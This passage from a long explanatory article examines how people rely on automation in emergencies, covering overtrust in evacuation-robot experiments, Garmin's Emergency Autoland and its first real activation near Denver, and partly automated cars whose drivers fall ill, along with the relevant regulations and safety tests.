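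The best-supported explanation is that people didn't consider another way out. Most participants said they had recognised the robot's earlier mistake, but many had looked almost entirely at the robot and had not noticed the exit sign. Wagner and colleagues concede that following the robot may not count as trust, because their definition requires a person to recognise that they have another option. Although 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, the researchers suspect they inferred this afterwards from their own behaviour. Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, still described this line of research as showing overtrust.

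A designer would give someone who trusts a robot too much a reason to doubt it, but would point out the other exit to someone who has not seen it.

### The simulations that predicted the opposite

The Georgia Tech team expected people to abandon a faulty robot because online participants had done so. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of a virtual maze twice, choosing each time whether to use a robot guide. In one version, 129 participants had to get out in time to "survive". After one bad round with the robot, about half of those who had used it stopped, compared with 3% after a good round.

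A second version, with 106 participants, used a one-dollar bonus as the incentive instead of survival. Reported trust again fell by 53% after a bad round, yet 42 of 60 people chose the robot again. Some did so out of curiosity, and others because they thought a poor guide was better than none. People can evidently keep using a machine after losing trust in it, so following a robot is an unreliable measure of trust.

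The team also ran a simulation with nearly the same plot as the staged fire, in which the robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room before the emergency began. The share of people who followed the robot dropped sharply there too. The real corridor differed from the simulations in two ways that seem important. It had smoke and noise, and the robot simply pointed, whereas the simulations asked people outright whether they wanted the robot's help, so everybody knew they could refuse. The experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences.

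An early test fits the second explanation. Robinette and Howard, in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, had 15 students escape from a virtual shopping mall several times. A third of them followed the robot every time, but four said they stopped trusting it when it passed a clearly marked exit, so those four had almost certainly seen the exit.

### Later tests, and the effect of a crowd

Wagner later repeated the physical test on a larger scale at Pennsylvania State University. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95% followed its guidance. This is good evidence that people will readily follow a robot to a less familiar exit, but much weaker evidence about whether a recent failure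 by the robot puts them off.

There is little independent evidence, and some of it suggests that most people would not follow a robot. Wagner's 2021 review mentions one physical test by another group, in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. Some more recent work addresses other questions. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), for instance, put 56 people through a virtual hotel fire to study how robots should get out of evacuees' way.

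Other people can draw evacuees away from a robot. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner tested 480 online participants in a virtual office. In some versions, a crowd ran left while the robot directed the participant right. The robot either led the way to the exit or stood still and pointed to another robot further on.

| Share who followed the robot | No crowd, good robot | No crowd, faulty robot | Crowd, good robot | Crowd, faulty robot |
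|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leads the way | 75% | 60% | 45% | 12% |
| Robots stand and point | 27% | 19% | 2% | 3% |

When the robot led the way and there was no crowd, its earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points, which could be chance in groups of about 60. With a crowd running the other way, the same mistake reduced the share by 33 points. A bad record seems to matter most when people can see an alternative, which may be why it mattered so little in the Georgia Tech corridor. A crowd is not necessarily a better guide, though, since people who all head for the same door can block it.

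The figures for pointing robots also show how much simulations can mislead. The 2023 physical test had an overall rate of 95%, so its version with several robots is unlikely to have had a rate as low as the 27% found in simulation. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes plans for physical tests in which actors ignore the robot or the robot changes its directions halfway.

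### Reasons that persuade without informing

Participants in the virtual mall had asked for a robot that explained why it was passing the nearest exit. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested explanations in the virtual office, with a robot that had already made a mistake and a crowd running the other way. About 60 people saw each message. The figure for people who saw no message comes from the earlier crowd experiment.

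| Robot's message | Share who followed |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, because it is an emergency robot | 32% |
| The request, because it knows the closest exit | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" is not a useful reason. The rise from 12% to 44% is almost certainly not due to chance, though the small differences between neighbouring rows could be. But the two exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive message was misleading, and the participants had no way to check it.

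A longer message explained that there was an emergency elsewhere in the building and that the robot knew the exits and could use its camera to find an unblocked one. It persuaded no more people than the short message and added about seven seconds to the evacuation. The long voice prompts on some defibrillators also cause delays.

Explanations can help people judge a machine when they have time to use them. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that operators managing uncrewed vehicles were better at deciding when to accept automated advice if they could see more of its basis. Showing them how confident the system was did not improve those decisions. These operators were doing a task they understood, without the smoke alarms of the staged fire.

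### Time pressure and stress

Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress hormones may make people passive in an emergency and willing to accept most instructions. The staged fire cannot show whether fear makes people rely on machines, because every participant experienced the smoke and alarm, leaving no calm group for comparison.

Research is mixed on whether people rely more on automation under time pressure. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people looked for forbidden items with or without an automated aid, and they did not rely on the aid more when they had to hurry. The aid was right only 85% of the time, and people were more accurate without it, so ignoring it made sense. The paper contrasts this with earlier studies by Rice and others, in which a highly reliable aid offset some of the effects of time pressure. Those studies put people under much greater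 time pressure, perhaps enough that they had no choice but to rely on the aid.

The difficulty of a task may itself affect how much people trust automation. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites evidence that trust increases as a task gets harder, but leaves open whether people then rely on automation too much.

In the route-planning experiment *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, urgent messages raised people's reported stress, but shortening the total time did not. An alarm that keeps telling people to hurry may therefore add to their stress without helping them choose an exit. These laboratory tasks are all much less frightening than a real fire, so they are weak evidence about what frightened people do.

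### When a warning comes too late or too early

Telling five people plainly that the robot had broken down made no difference a few minutes later. The timing may have been part of the problem. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), a simulated robot apologised for a mistake, promised to do better or gave a reason to follow it. These messages restored trust when they came as the person was choosing an exit, but not straight after the mistake. All of them were meant to raise trust, so it is only a guess that warnings work the same way. If they do, a warning has to appear at the moment of choice, and a notice read on the way in will do little.

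An obvious error during the emergency itself did stop some people from following the robot. Robinette and his co-authors concluded that such robots must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. Penn State's *CAREER* project addresses the problem with robots meant to actively prevent overtrust. But a robot with an out-of-date map does not detect the error, and will point to a bricked-up door as firmly as to an open one. Wagner's design principles include making the robot look authoritative, with beacon lights and forceful gestures, which would also make people more likely to follow a faulty robot.

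Wagner's first principle is that a robot must do no harm, and that having no robot is better than having one that adds to the danger. This suggests that a robot that cannot confirm its route is clear should, by default, switch off its lights, lower its arms and move out of the way. People are more likely to notice the exit sign when the robot isn't drawing their attention.

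## The aircraft that lands itself when the pilot cannot

When the only pilot of a small aircraft collapses, the passengers usually have no alternative to automated help. Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, built Emergency Autoland for this situation. It flies the aircraft to an airport, lands and stops on the runway without human input.

The aviation news outlet The Air Current traces the idea behind Garmin's Autoland to a 1999 Learjet crash in South Dakota. The cabin lost pressure, incapacitating both pilots, and neither answered air traffic control for nearly four hours. All six people on board died, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The US Federal Aviation Administration first approved Autoland in 2020. Daleo (2026) counts more than 15 aircraft models that offer it in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. The first buyers were mostly owners who flew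 without a second pilot, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026).

### One button and a clear instruction

Suppose Nadia, who has never flown an aircraft, is sitting beside her brother-in-law in his Piper M600 when he slumps forward and stops answering. She lifts a guard at the top of the instrument panel and presses the button underneath. In a Cirrus jet, the button is on the ceiling. Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* that passengers in that aircraft can reach a button from several places in the cabin.

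The screens then replace the pilot's instruments with a display meant for a passenger. Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence* describes a simplified map, dials labelled "speed" and "altitude", and an instruction to keep hands and feet away from the controls. The controls now move by themselves, and a foot resting on a rudder pedal could block them. A voice gives the same information through the headsets and cockpit speakers. Before landing, the system reminds Nadia to fasten her seat belt, and afterwards it explains how to undo the belt and open the door.

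The passenger can also talk to air traffic controllers if she has a headset, sits in a front seat and follows the touchscreen prompts. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that frantic passengers were one of the company's biggest worries. The touchscreen gives them something useful to do, well away from the flight controls and the button that disconnects the autopilot.

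Autoland therefore requires even less of its user than a public defibrillator does. But Nadia has to know that the button exists. In *Emergency Autoland*, a guide from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Franklin (2021) urges pilots to brief their passengers before every flight. Nadia also has to decide that her brother-in-law is ill and not dozing. If she is wrong, he can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing either the main autopilot button or the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke.

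### When nobody presses the button

Autoland can also start by itself, which protects a pilot flying alone. The triggers vary between aircraft, but there are three main ones.

- **Loss of cabin pressure.** A separate function, Emergency Descent Mode, takes the aircraft down, by default to 15,000 feet. If nobody intervenes, Autoland follows.
- **Erratic flying.** The autopilot levels the aircraft, and Autoland takes over if the pilot then does nothing for long enough.
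- **Inactivity.** After a long period without input, a message on the display asks whether the pilot is alert. Pressing one key is enough to answer.

According to *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, the system takes control within ten seconds of someone pressing the button, but two minutes after an automatic trigger. The difference makes sense because a person who presses a guarded button has probably seen something wrong, whereas a pilot who has touched nothing may be fine.

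### From the mayday call to the runway

Once in control, Autoland sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code and transmits a mayday call on the pilot's last frequency. It then normally flies straight for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other aircraft, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*. A second message includes the words "pilot incapacitation" and the aircraft's position, destination, runway and time until landing.

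To choose the destination, the software ranks airports within 200 nautical miles (370 km), or within the range of the remaining fuel if that is shorter. It accounts for runway length and width, wind, weather and terrain. The airport must have a published approach that can be flown by satellite navigation. The software ranks airports with a control tower higher and is unlikely to pick one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year.

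The aircraft descends, raises its nose just before touchdown, and brakes to a halt in the middle of the runway. On most models the system also shuts down the engines. It then broadcasts a warning that a disabled aircraft is blocking the runway.

### Certification without a supervisor

Airliners have landed themselves in fog for decades, but the rules for those systems require two or three copies of critical equipment and suitably equipped airports. Regulators want no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours in large passenger aircraft. Straub said meeting this standard would have kept Autoland out of most small aircraft.

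Garmin argued instead that its system would activate after the catastrophe had already happened. To use invented numbers, suppose passengers have a 10% chance of surviving when their only pilot collapses, and Autoland fails once in every 100 uses. Autoland would raise their chance to 99%, but a healthy pilot who used it for 200 routine landings a year could expect two failures. A system that is far too unreliable for ordinary use can therefore be good enough for an emergency. The FAA and EASA broadly accepted the argument, although neither Garmin nor the FAA would tell The Air Current which requirements had been relaxed. The King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation".

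The same assumption meant that Garmin could not rely on a competent person to monitor the system. Straub said Garmin designed it to work even if the crew "were able to do nothing". It still needs fuel, working avionics and controls that move freely. If the aircraft loses the satellite signal, it flies straight until the signal returns. Autoland cannot detect other aircraft or follow a controller's instructions, and it will not abandon a landing even if something is on the runway. Older versions of the software do not read notices of closed runways, so they may choose a closed runway.

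Sources disagree about whether the aircraft can obey commands from its collision-avoidance equipment. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the international controllers' federation, states that it can. The British notice states that it will not, and the FAA describes the emergency landing and collision-avoidance systems as unconnected. The regulators are probably right, and it is safer for other pilots to assume that the aircraft will not obey these commands.

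Controllers are therefore unusual third-party supervisors, because they cannot correct the aircraft and can only move everything else out of its way. The British regulator tells them to assume a medical emergency on board. IFATCA supports such systems but objects that no international standard governs their behaviour or broadcasts. It adds that many controllers are not required, or even able, to listen to the emergency frequency, where Autoland broadcasts much of its information. Some cars can stop when a driver no longer responds, but an aircraft has to keep flying through airspace that others are using until it reaches a runway.

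### The landing near Denver

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200, a twin-propeller aircraft, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had installed Autoland that February, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically.

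*King Air autolands in Colorado*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, reconstructs the flight from tracking data and radio recordings. The aircraft took off at 1:43 pm. By 2:05 it was level at 18,000 feet over high ground, about 25 nautical miles from Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, and the control tower there was already keeping other traffic away. A synthetic voice then reported "pilot incapacitation" on the tower's frequency. Recordings of that frequency contain no human voice from the aircraft. About a minute before the landing, the controller cleared the King Air to use any runway, "if you can hear me".

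The aircraft landed safely around 2:20, and the controllers closed the airport while emergency crews responded. A fire service video shows two people with backpacks climbing out while the propellers were still turning, and neither needed treatment.

The first news reports repeated the automated message of pilot incapacitation as fact. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* has the error in its headline, and ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) now carries a correction. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, explained that both pilots had been conscious and had decided to leave the system on. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* lists the company's reasons for that decision, which were cloud, mountains, ice, an unexplained loss of pressure, and the "binary (all-or-nothing)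 function" of the emergency systems. The company added that the pilots monitored Autoland and were ready to take over.

The all-or-nothing design also explains much of the confusion. Another pilot in the area recorded one of the crew saying that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. One witness heard a man on that frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. But the tower might not hear a correction to the message there, and the crew would have had to cancel Autoland to speak on the tower's own frequency.

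Little official information is available. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* quotes the FAA as saying it was investigating and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, as saying it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate. The explanation of the crew's decision comes from their employer, which had an obvious interest in defending it, but the statement fits the radio recordings and the video.

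It is less clear that the pilots were well placed to supervise. The Air Current points out that the flight manual supplement describes Autoland only in outline and does not mention that it cannot abandon a landing. If something had gone wrong, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame, even though Garmin designed the system assuming they would be unconscious.

### The passenger nobody has tested in an emergency

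The Denver landing is good evidence that the equipment can work in real mountains, ice and traffic. One success cannot establish a failure rate, so Garmin's flight tests remain the main evidence of reliability. The landing is almost no evidence of whether Nadia could use the equipment, because nobody on board had to find the button, understand the screens or keep their feet off the pedals while panicking.

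In October 2026, Daleo still counted only one recorded real-world activation, evidently meaning a complete one. IFATCA describes a partial, unwanted activation near Austin in September 2024, after an unidentified object struck a Cirrus jet. Preliminary data showed that Autoland switched on twice, for ten seconds each time, and that the pilot landed the jet.

Passengers occasionally face the situation Autoland was designed for. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that a passenger safely landed a different model of King Air in 2024 after the pilot suffered a fatal cardiac arrest. A useful experiment would put people with no flying experience in a simulator, give half of them the usual briefing, and have the pilot collapse without warning. The defibrillator trials suggest that participants would fail at small physical steps, such as lifting the guard or finding the headset. Overtrust would matter less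 than it did in the staged fire, because a passenger who cannot fly has no better option to overlook.

### Acting before there is proof

An automatic trigger has to infer incapacity from indirect signs. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen et al., 2024) studied this problem for EASA, which was considering airliners with only one pilot at the controls during cruise. It found that highly sensitive monitors give many false warnings, while highly specific ones warn too late. A pilot may have to be asleep or dead for several minutes before the software can report it reliably. Human colleagues also take time to notice subtle incapacitation, between 30 seconds and four minutes in a 1971 simulator study that the report cites.

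False alarms outnumber real ones because pilots are so rarely incapacitated. For airline pilots aged 55 to 64, Rutten and colleagues put the upper estimate of sudden, complete incapacitation at about one case per million flight hours. A monitor that caught every case but gave one false alarm per 10,000 flight hours would produce nearly 100 false alarms for each real one. Private pilots may collapse more often, but probably not often enough for real alarms to outnumber false ones.

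Taking over can still be right when the evidence that the pilot is incapacitated is weak. Let *p* be the probability of incapacitation, *L* the added risk of death from waiting if the pilot is incapacitated, and *C* the added risk from taking over if the pilot is not. Taking over is safer when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*). For illustration, if waiting adds a 5% risk and a mistaken takeover adds 0.1%, the threshold is only about 2%. A cancel button keeps *C* low because a healthy pilot can reverse a mistaken takeover, but crowded airspace raises *C*.

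The harm from waiting also varies. Two extra minutes in level flight on autopilot make little difference to the passengers but could matter a great deal to a pilot in cardiac arrest. After a loss of cabin pressure, the pilot may have very little time to respond. This is a good reason to begin the descent first and determine later whether the pilot is incapacitated, as Garmin's system does.

Near Denver, the automatic trigger treated a lack of intervention as a sign of incapacity, when the pilots had decided not to intervene. Leaving Autoland on was reasonable in either case, so the wrong inference did not harm the flight. The mistake was broadcasting that inference as fact. "No pilot input" would have been accurate, and controllers could still have prepared for a medical emergency. Garmin could also let a conscious crew report that they are well while leaving Autoland engaged, though it would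 have to put that option where a frightened passenger would not press it by accident.

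## The partly automated car with a sick driver

Unlike an aircraft, a car can stop when the person in control collapses. Its designers can therefore choose whether it stops and waits for help or takes the driver to a hospital, a choice Garmin's engineers did not have. Carmakers have deliberately built cars that stop. A few sick drivers have improvised the trip to hospital using systems that, unlike Emergency Autoland, were designed on the assumption that a competent person is watching the whole time.

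### What Level 2 asks of the driver

SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes a standard that sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of approval rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), states that only systems at Level 3 and above may let the driver stop paying attention.

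The level describes who is responsible rather than what the car can do. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can take motorway exits, cross roundabouts and turn at junctions. Tesla still classes it as Level 2 in *Article 39*, a submission seeking exemptions from the European rules, because the design leaves the driver to supervise and intervene. Such a car may well manage a whole journey by itself, but it depends on the driver to catch its mistakes.

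### A heart attack on Interstate 20

On 15 November 2025, a man was driving from Atlanta, Georgia, towards Birmingham, Alabama, in a Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving switched on. At about 3:50 am he phoned his son, Jack Brandt. Krajekian's *A 2026 Tesla Model Y on FSD Kept Driving* quotes the son's account at length. The father had severe chest pain, could barely stay conscious and could no longer control the car safely. The son added his grandfather to the call, and the grandfather contacted an uncle, who knew of a hospital in Carrollton. The son then sent the hospital's location to the car through Tesla's phone app, which he could do as an authorised user.

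The car had just passed the Carrollton exit. It took the next one, turned round and drove back along the interstate and then local roads to the emergency entrance, where staff were waiting. The father survived a heart attack of the most dangerous kind, with a completely blocked artery.

The son could provide only limited third-party supervision. He could change the car's destination, but he couldn't see the road or apply the brakes. Only the driver, who was close to passing out, could correct the car's driving.

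Accounts of the trip differ. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Helped Save a Driver's Life* (2026) names the son Jake and says the car was heading into downtown Atlanta. EVXL's *Tesla FSD v14 Drove a Man to the ER* matches the son's account about Carrollton and adds that the father selected the fastest driving style, "Mad Max", which US regulators were already investigating after reports of speeding. EVXL also describes a navigation screenshot showing the car 9.4 miles from the hospital at 4:31 am. If the times are right, the father reached the hospital more than 45 minutes after he phoned.

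The son reports that, according to the doctors, his father would have died if he had pulled over and waited for an ambulance. They may be right, but it depends on how quickly an ambulance could have reached him, and the crew could have started treatment at the roadside. A heart attack can turn into a cardiac arrest at any moment, and a car cannot give chest compressions or a defibrillator shock.

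Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency* (2026) is more cautious and says the change of route "likely helped save the man's life". In a disclaimer below the story, Tesla tells anyone with symptoms of a heart attack to "pull over safely, stop the vehicle and call 911 immediately". It then invites readers to book a demo drive. Tesla is therefore promoting its product with a case in which the driver did the opposite of what the company advises. The advice can be right for drivers in general even if it would have been wrong for this man, but a frightened driver is more likely to remember the story than the disclaimer.

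The trip also depended on the father staying at least partly alert. Tesla's European submission describes a system that monitors the driver and gives increasingly strong warnings. After prolonged inattention, it tells the driver to take over immediately, and if the driver doesn't respond, it slows the car to a stop. The father could still make a phone call and change a setting, so he may have looked attentive enough to the system. If he had fainted, the car should have stopped on the interstate instead of continuing to the hospital.

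### Two earlier trips to hospital

In July 2016 Joshua Neally, a Missouri lawyer, was driving to work in a Tesla Model X he had bought about a week earlier. On the way, his chest began to hurt badly. Hider reports in *Tesla autopilot drives man to hospital, saves his life* that the car's Autopilot, an earlier and simpler system, steered him through 20 miles of highway traffic. He drove the last part himself, through the hospital's parking lot. Doctors found a blood clot in his lungs. Neally told a reporter that he couldn't have controlled an ordinary car on the highway in so much pain. He also remembered little of the drive, so it is doubtful that he was supervising the car properly.

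In 2024, MaxPaul Franklin's insulin pump failed, leaving him severely dehydrated and with dangerously high blood sugar. The Driven's *Autonomous EV saves man* (2024) reports that he managed to get into his Model Y and switch on Full Self-Driving, which took him to hospital. EVXL reports that the trip was 13 miles and that he had a mild heart attack. This happened the day after Tesla began offering American owners a free one-month trial of the system, so he may have been almost as new to it as Neally was to Autopilot.

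Unlike Jack Brandt's father, Franklin fell ill before he set out. He chose to get into a car although he was in no condition to drive, when he could have called an ambulance instead. This may be the more worrying use of the technology, because publicity about successful trips could encourage it.

### Taking over for the first time

In The Driven's *Tesla using FSD tries to drive its owner into a lake* (2026), a car running a recent version of Full Self-Driving turned right too early and headed down a boat ramp. When the owner repeated the drive, the car passed the ramp correctly at least once. An alert driver can brake when this happens, but one doubled up in pain might not look up in time, and a new owner has had little chance to learn where the system makes mistakes.

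Even healthy drivers vary greatly in how fast they take over from the car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took about 2 to 26 seconds. With a range this wide, a designer who plans for the average driver will give some people far too little time. People generally react faster in an emergency, though, so the longest times don't show how long a driver would take to avoid a crash.

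In *Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers' Takeover Performance and Automation Trust* (2017), Sebastian Hergeth, Lutz Lorenz and Josef Krems compared four groups of drivers in a simulator. One group had no preparation, one read a description of the request to take over, one practised responding to it, and one did both. Preparation improved the first takeover more than the second. The unprepared drivers trusted the automation most, both before and after using it, even though they were the least ready to correct it.

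Neither study tested people who were ill, and in both the car prompted the driver to take over, as a Level 3 system would. The driver on the boat ramp had to notice the car's mistake without a prompt, which is harder.

UNECE's regulation also warns that drivers may supervise a better system less, because they are more likely to trust it always to work. The regulation requires manufacturers to provide free information about what the system can and cannot do, but acknowledges that nobody can guarantee that drivers read or understand it. Someone who falls ill in the first week of owning the car may not have read it.

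### The missing count of attempts

Three successful trips in ten years are not evidence that the practice is safe, because people who arrive are much more likely to tell the story than people who don't. Suppose 1,000 sick drivers a year let their cars take them to hospital, and one in every 100 who arrive tells a reporter. The public would hear about ten rescues if 990 drivers arrived safely and about seven if only 700 did, so nobody could tell from the stories alone whether 10 people had crashed or 300.

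The crashes would be hard to recognise. Police might find a car against a barrier and a dead driver, with no sign that the driver had been trying to reach a hospital. A survivor might remember very little, as Neally did. Investigators would have to combine the car's data with medical findings to establish what happened.

Public records do not fill this gap. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor of AI incidents, and its entry *Tesla Autopilot Saves Driver During Heart Attack Emergency* records Franklin's trip. The entry relies on press reports, all from the Balkans, and according to its AI-generated summary he fell ill while driving, which contradicts the account in The Driven. A rescue can thus enter the record because newspapers liked the story, but an unexplained crash cannot enter that way. Tesla publishes other successes, including *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)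 Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026), about a 93-year-old woman who can now visit her son 400 miles away. In a footnote, Tesla states that the driver must remain ready to take over at any time.

Official reporting has a similar gap. UNECE's regulation defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision with the system switched on in which someone needed medical attention or a device such as an airbag deployed. This excludes trips in which a sick driver arrives safely or the car nearly hits somebody on the way, so the reports don't provide the total number of attempts needed to calculate a failure rate.

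In its European submission, Tesla reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions per mile in ordinary driving with Full Self-Driving than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. The company acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, so people may have used the system on easier drives. More importantly for a sick driver, Tesla attributes the low collision rates partly to drivers' ability to take over, so the figures don't apply to a car whose driver is barely conscious.

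A proper assessment would need at least the following:

- the number of trips on which a sick driver left the system on, including those that ended in a crash or an emergency stop
- the driver-monitoring warnings, the system's errors and any corrections by the driver on each trip
- medical outcomes, and injuries to other road users
- the outcomes of similar patients who pulled over and called an ambulance, with the time it took to arrive

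Carmakers' logs could show that a destination changed to a hospital mid-trip, but not whether the driver was having a heart attack or visiting a relative. Emergency departments could ask patients how they travelled there, and researchers could link the answers to the cars' logs with the patients' consent. This would miss people who died on the way, unless coroners and crash investigators also looked for them.

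### Cars that stop for an unresponsive driver

Several carmakers sell a function that stops the car if the driver becomes unresponsive. *Emergency Assist*, from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, presents it as a response to a medical emergency. A Volkswagen film about the ID.7 shows the sequence. While keeping to its lane, the car gives visual and audible warnings, then brakes with a short jolt and, on some versions, tugs the seat belt. If the driver still doesn't react, the car makes a controlled stop and warns other road users.

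According to the manual for the Seat Leon, the car then unlocks its doors, switches on the interior lights and applies the parking brake. Depending on its equipment, it also makes an emergency call. The lights and unlocked doors are sensible because they let a passer-by see the driver and get in, which matters a great deal if the driver needs chest compressions.

A driver who recovers can cancel the stop. According to Volvo's *Emergency stop assist*, steering, braking or accelerating is enough. Kia's *Deceleration and steering control* lists controlling the steering wheel as one way to cancel. Easy cancellation protects a healthy driver from a false alarm, as the cancel button does in Emergency Autoland. But a driver who slumps onto the wheel or has a seizure with a foot on the accelerator could cancel the stop by accident, unless the software can tell these movements from deliberate ones.

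UNECE's *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)* defines RMF as an emergency function that can steer an unresponsive driver's car to a safe stop. The rule that permits it passed with 7 votes in favour, none against and 27 abstentions, according to UNECE's *UN R79* (2021). When Norway's expert asked about risks, the carmakers' association replied that zero risk did not exist. It added that it knew of no crash or critical situation caused by these systems, and of no police report suggesting one. That is weak reassurance, for the same reason that the hospital stories are weak evidence. When Germany's expert asked about the danger to pedestrians and whether the car should be allowed to change lanes, the association said the approval assessment would clarify these points.

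Regulation 171 later made the function compulsory for the Level 2 systems it covers. Its original 2024 text sets the following latest permitted times for a driver who looks away from the road.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
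| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begun the emergency response that stops the car |

At 110 km/h, a car covers about 550 metres in 18 seconds. Manufacturers may have the car act sooner or skip steps. A car that can suggest or start lane changes itself must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway, where that is possible and safe. The regulation acknowledges that monitoring detects physical signs, such as where the driver is looking, but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged. A man in severe pain who keeps staring ahead with his hands on the wheel could pass for attentive.

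The UN rules are still changing. UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* shows that the working party on automated vehicles approved more amendments to Regulation 171 in January 2026 and sent them for a vote in June. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair replied that the working party would welcome safety data. Norway's representative also worried that allowing more hands-off driving would bring these systems too close to full automation. UNECE's *UN R79* (2026) covers a narrower change, agreed in September, to the stopping function. The hazard lights would come on at least five seconds after the warning, to mark the start of an intervention. A final vote is due in March 2027. The United States does not apply these rules, so they did not govern the drive to Carrollton.

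### What the 2026 safety ratings test

Euro NCAP, which tests new cars and awards them stars, now gives carmakers a reason to fit the stopping function. In *Euro NCAP*, the European Transport Safety Council welcomes the 2026 tests and notes that they reward cars for detecting a medical emergency. The reward is small, since responding to an unresponsive driver earns 2 of the 25 points for driver monitoring under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026).

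The protocol counts drivers as unresponsive if their eyes have been closed for at least six seconds, or if they don't look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning. The car must give a distinct warning and intervene no more than five seconds after that warning starts. It must then stop or slow to below 10 km/h, and may do so in its original lane, a slower lane, the hard shoulder or an emergency area. The protocol's definition of the emergency function does not include a call for help.

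Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) sets out a single spot check for carmakers that claim the function. A test driver either closes their eyes for at least 13 seconds, starting with the head in a neutral position, or looks down at their lap for at least 14, and continues until the intervention has finished. This is a fair test of whether the function works at all, but the driver is healthy and sitting more or less upright. A good score is therefore limited evidence that the car would respond correctly to a person having a seizure or falling sideways out of the camera's view.

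### Stopping or driving on

A driver whose eyes have closed may have dozed off, fainted or died. Stopping is reasonable in each case, so the car doesn't need to detect which has happened. Driving to a hospital makes sense in only some of them, and the car would have to make the trip without the supervision it needs.

Regulation 171 largely settles the matter in favour of stopping. The car may not begin a manoeuvre, such as a turn or lane change, if it detects that the driver is disengaged or while it is warning the driver about disengagement. Leaving a motorway, turning round and rejoining it takes several manoeuvres, so under these rules the drive to Carrollton could not have continued if the monitoring system had recognised how ill the driver was.

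Tesla has asked European regulators for an exemption from this restriction. It argues that drivers are attentive anyway, because the monitoring system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America. But 2.5% is still about 13 million lane changes, and the percentage doesn't show how safely the car completed them, which is what matters for a sick driver.

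Letting the car finish some manoeuvres, such as reaching the next exit, could be safer for everyone than stopping immediately. A car that stops in a live lane at four in the morning may get hit from behind. If it stops on an empty road without calling anyone, it may prevent a crash but does little else for the sick driver.

One reader quoted by Krajekian wanted the car to drive to the nearest hospital if its driver became unconscious or, if the law forbade that, to send its location to the emergency services. Sending the location seems better for current Level 2 cars, because an ambulance can go straight to a stationary car, and an unconscious person may not survive a drive during which nobody can help. The nearest hospital may also be the wrong one. Jack Brandt's family learned from an uncle about Carrollton, which EVXL reports has heart specialists on call at all hours, but most drivers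 will not have a relative who can suggest a suitable hospital.

Better sensors might help a car recognise illness. EVXL reports that the 2026 Model Y has radar that can detect heartbeats and breathing, although the software could not yet act on a suspected heart attack. Such a monitor would have the same problem with false alarms as a monitor for pilots.

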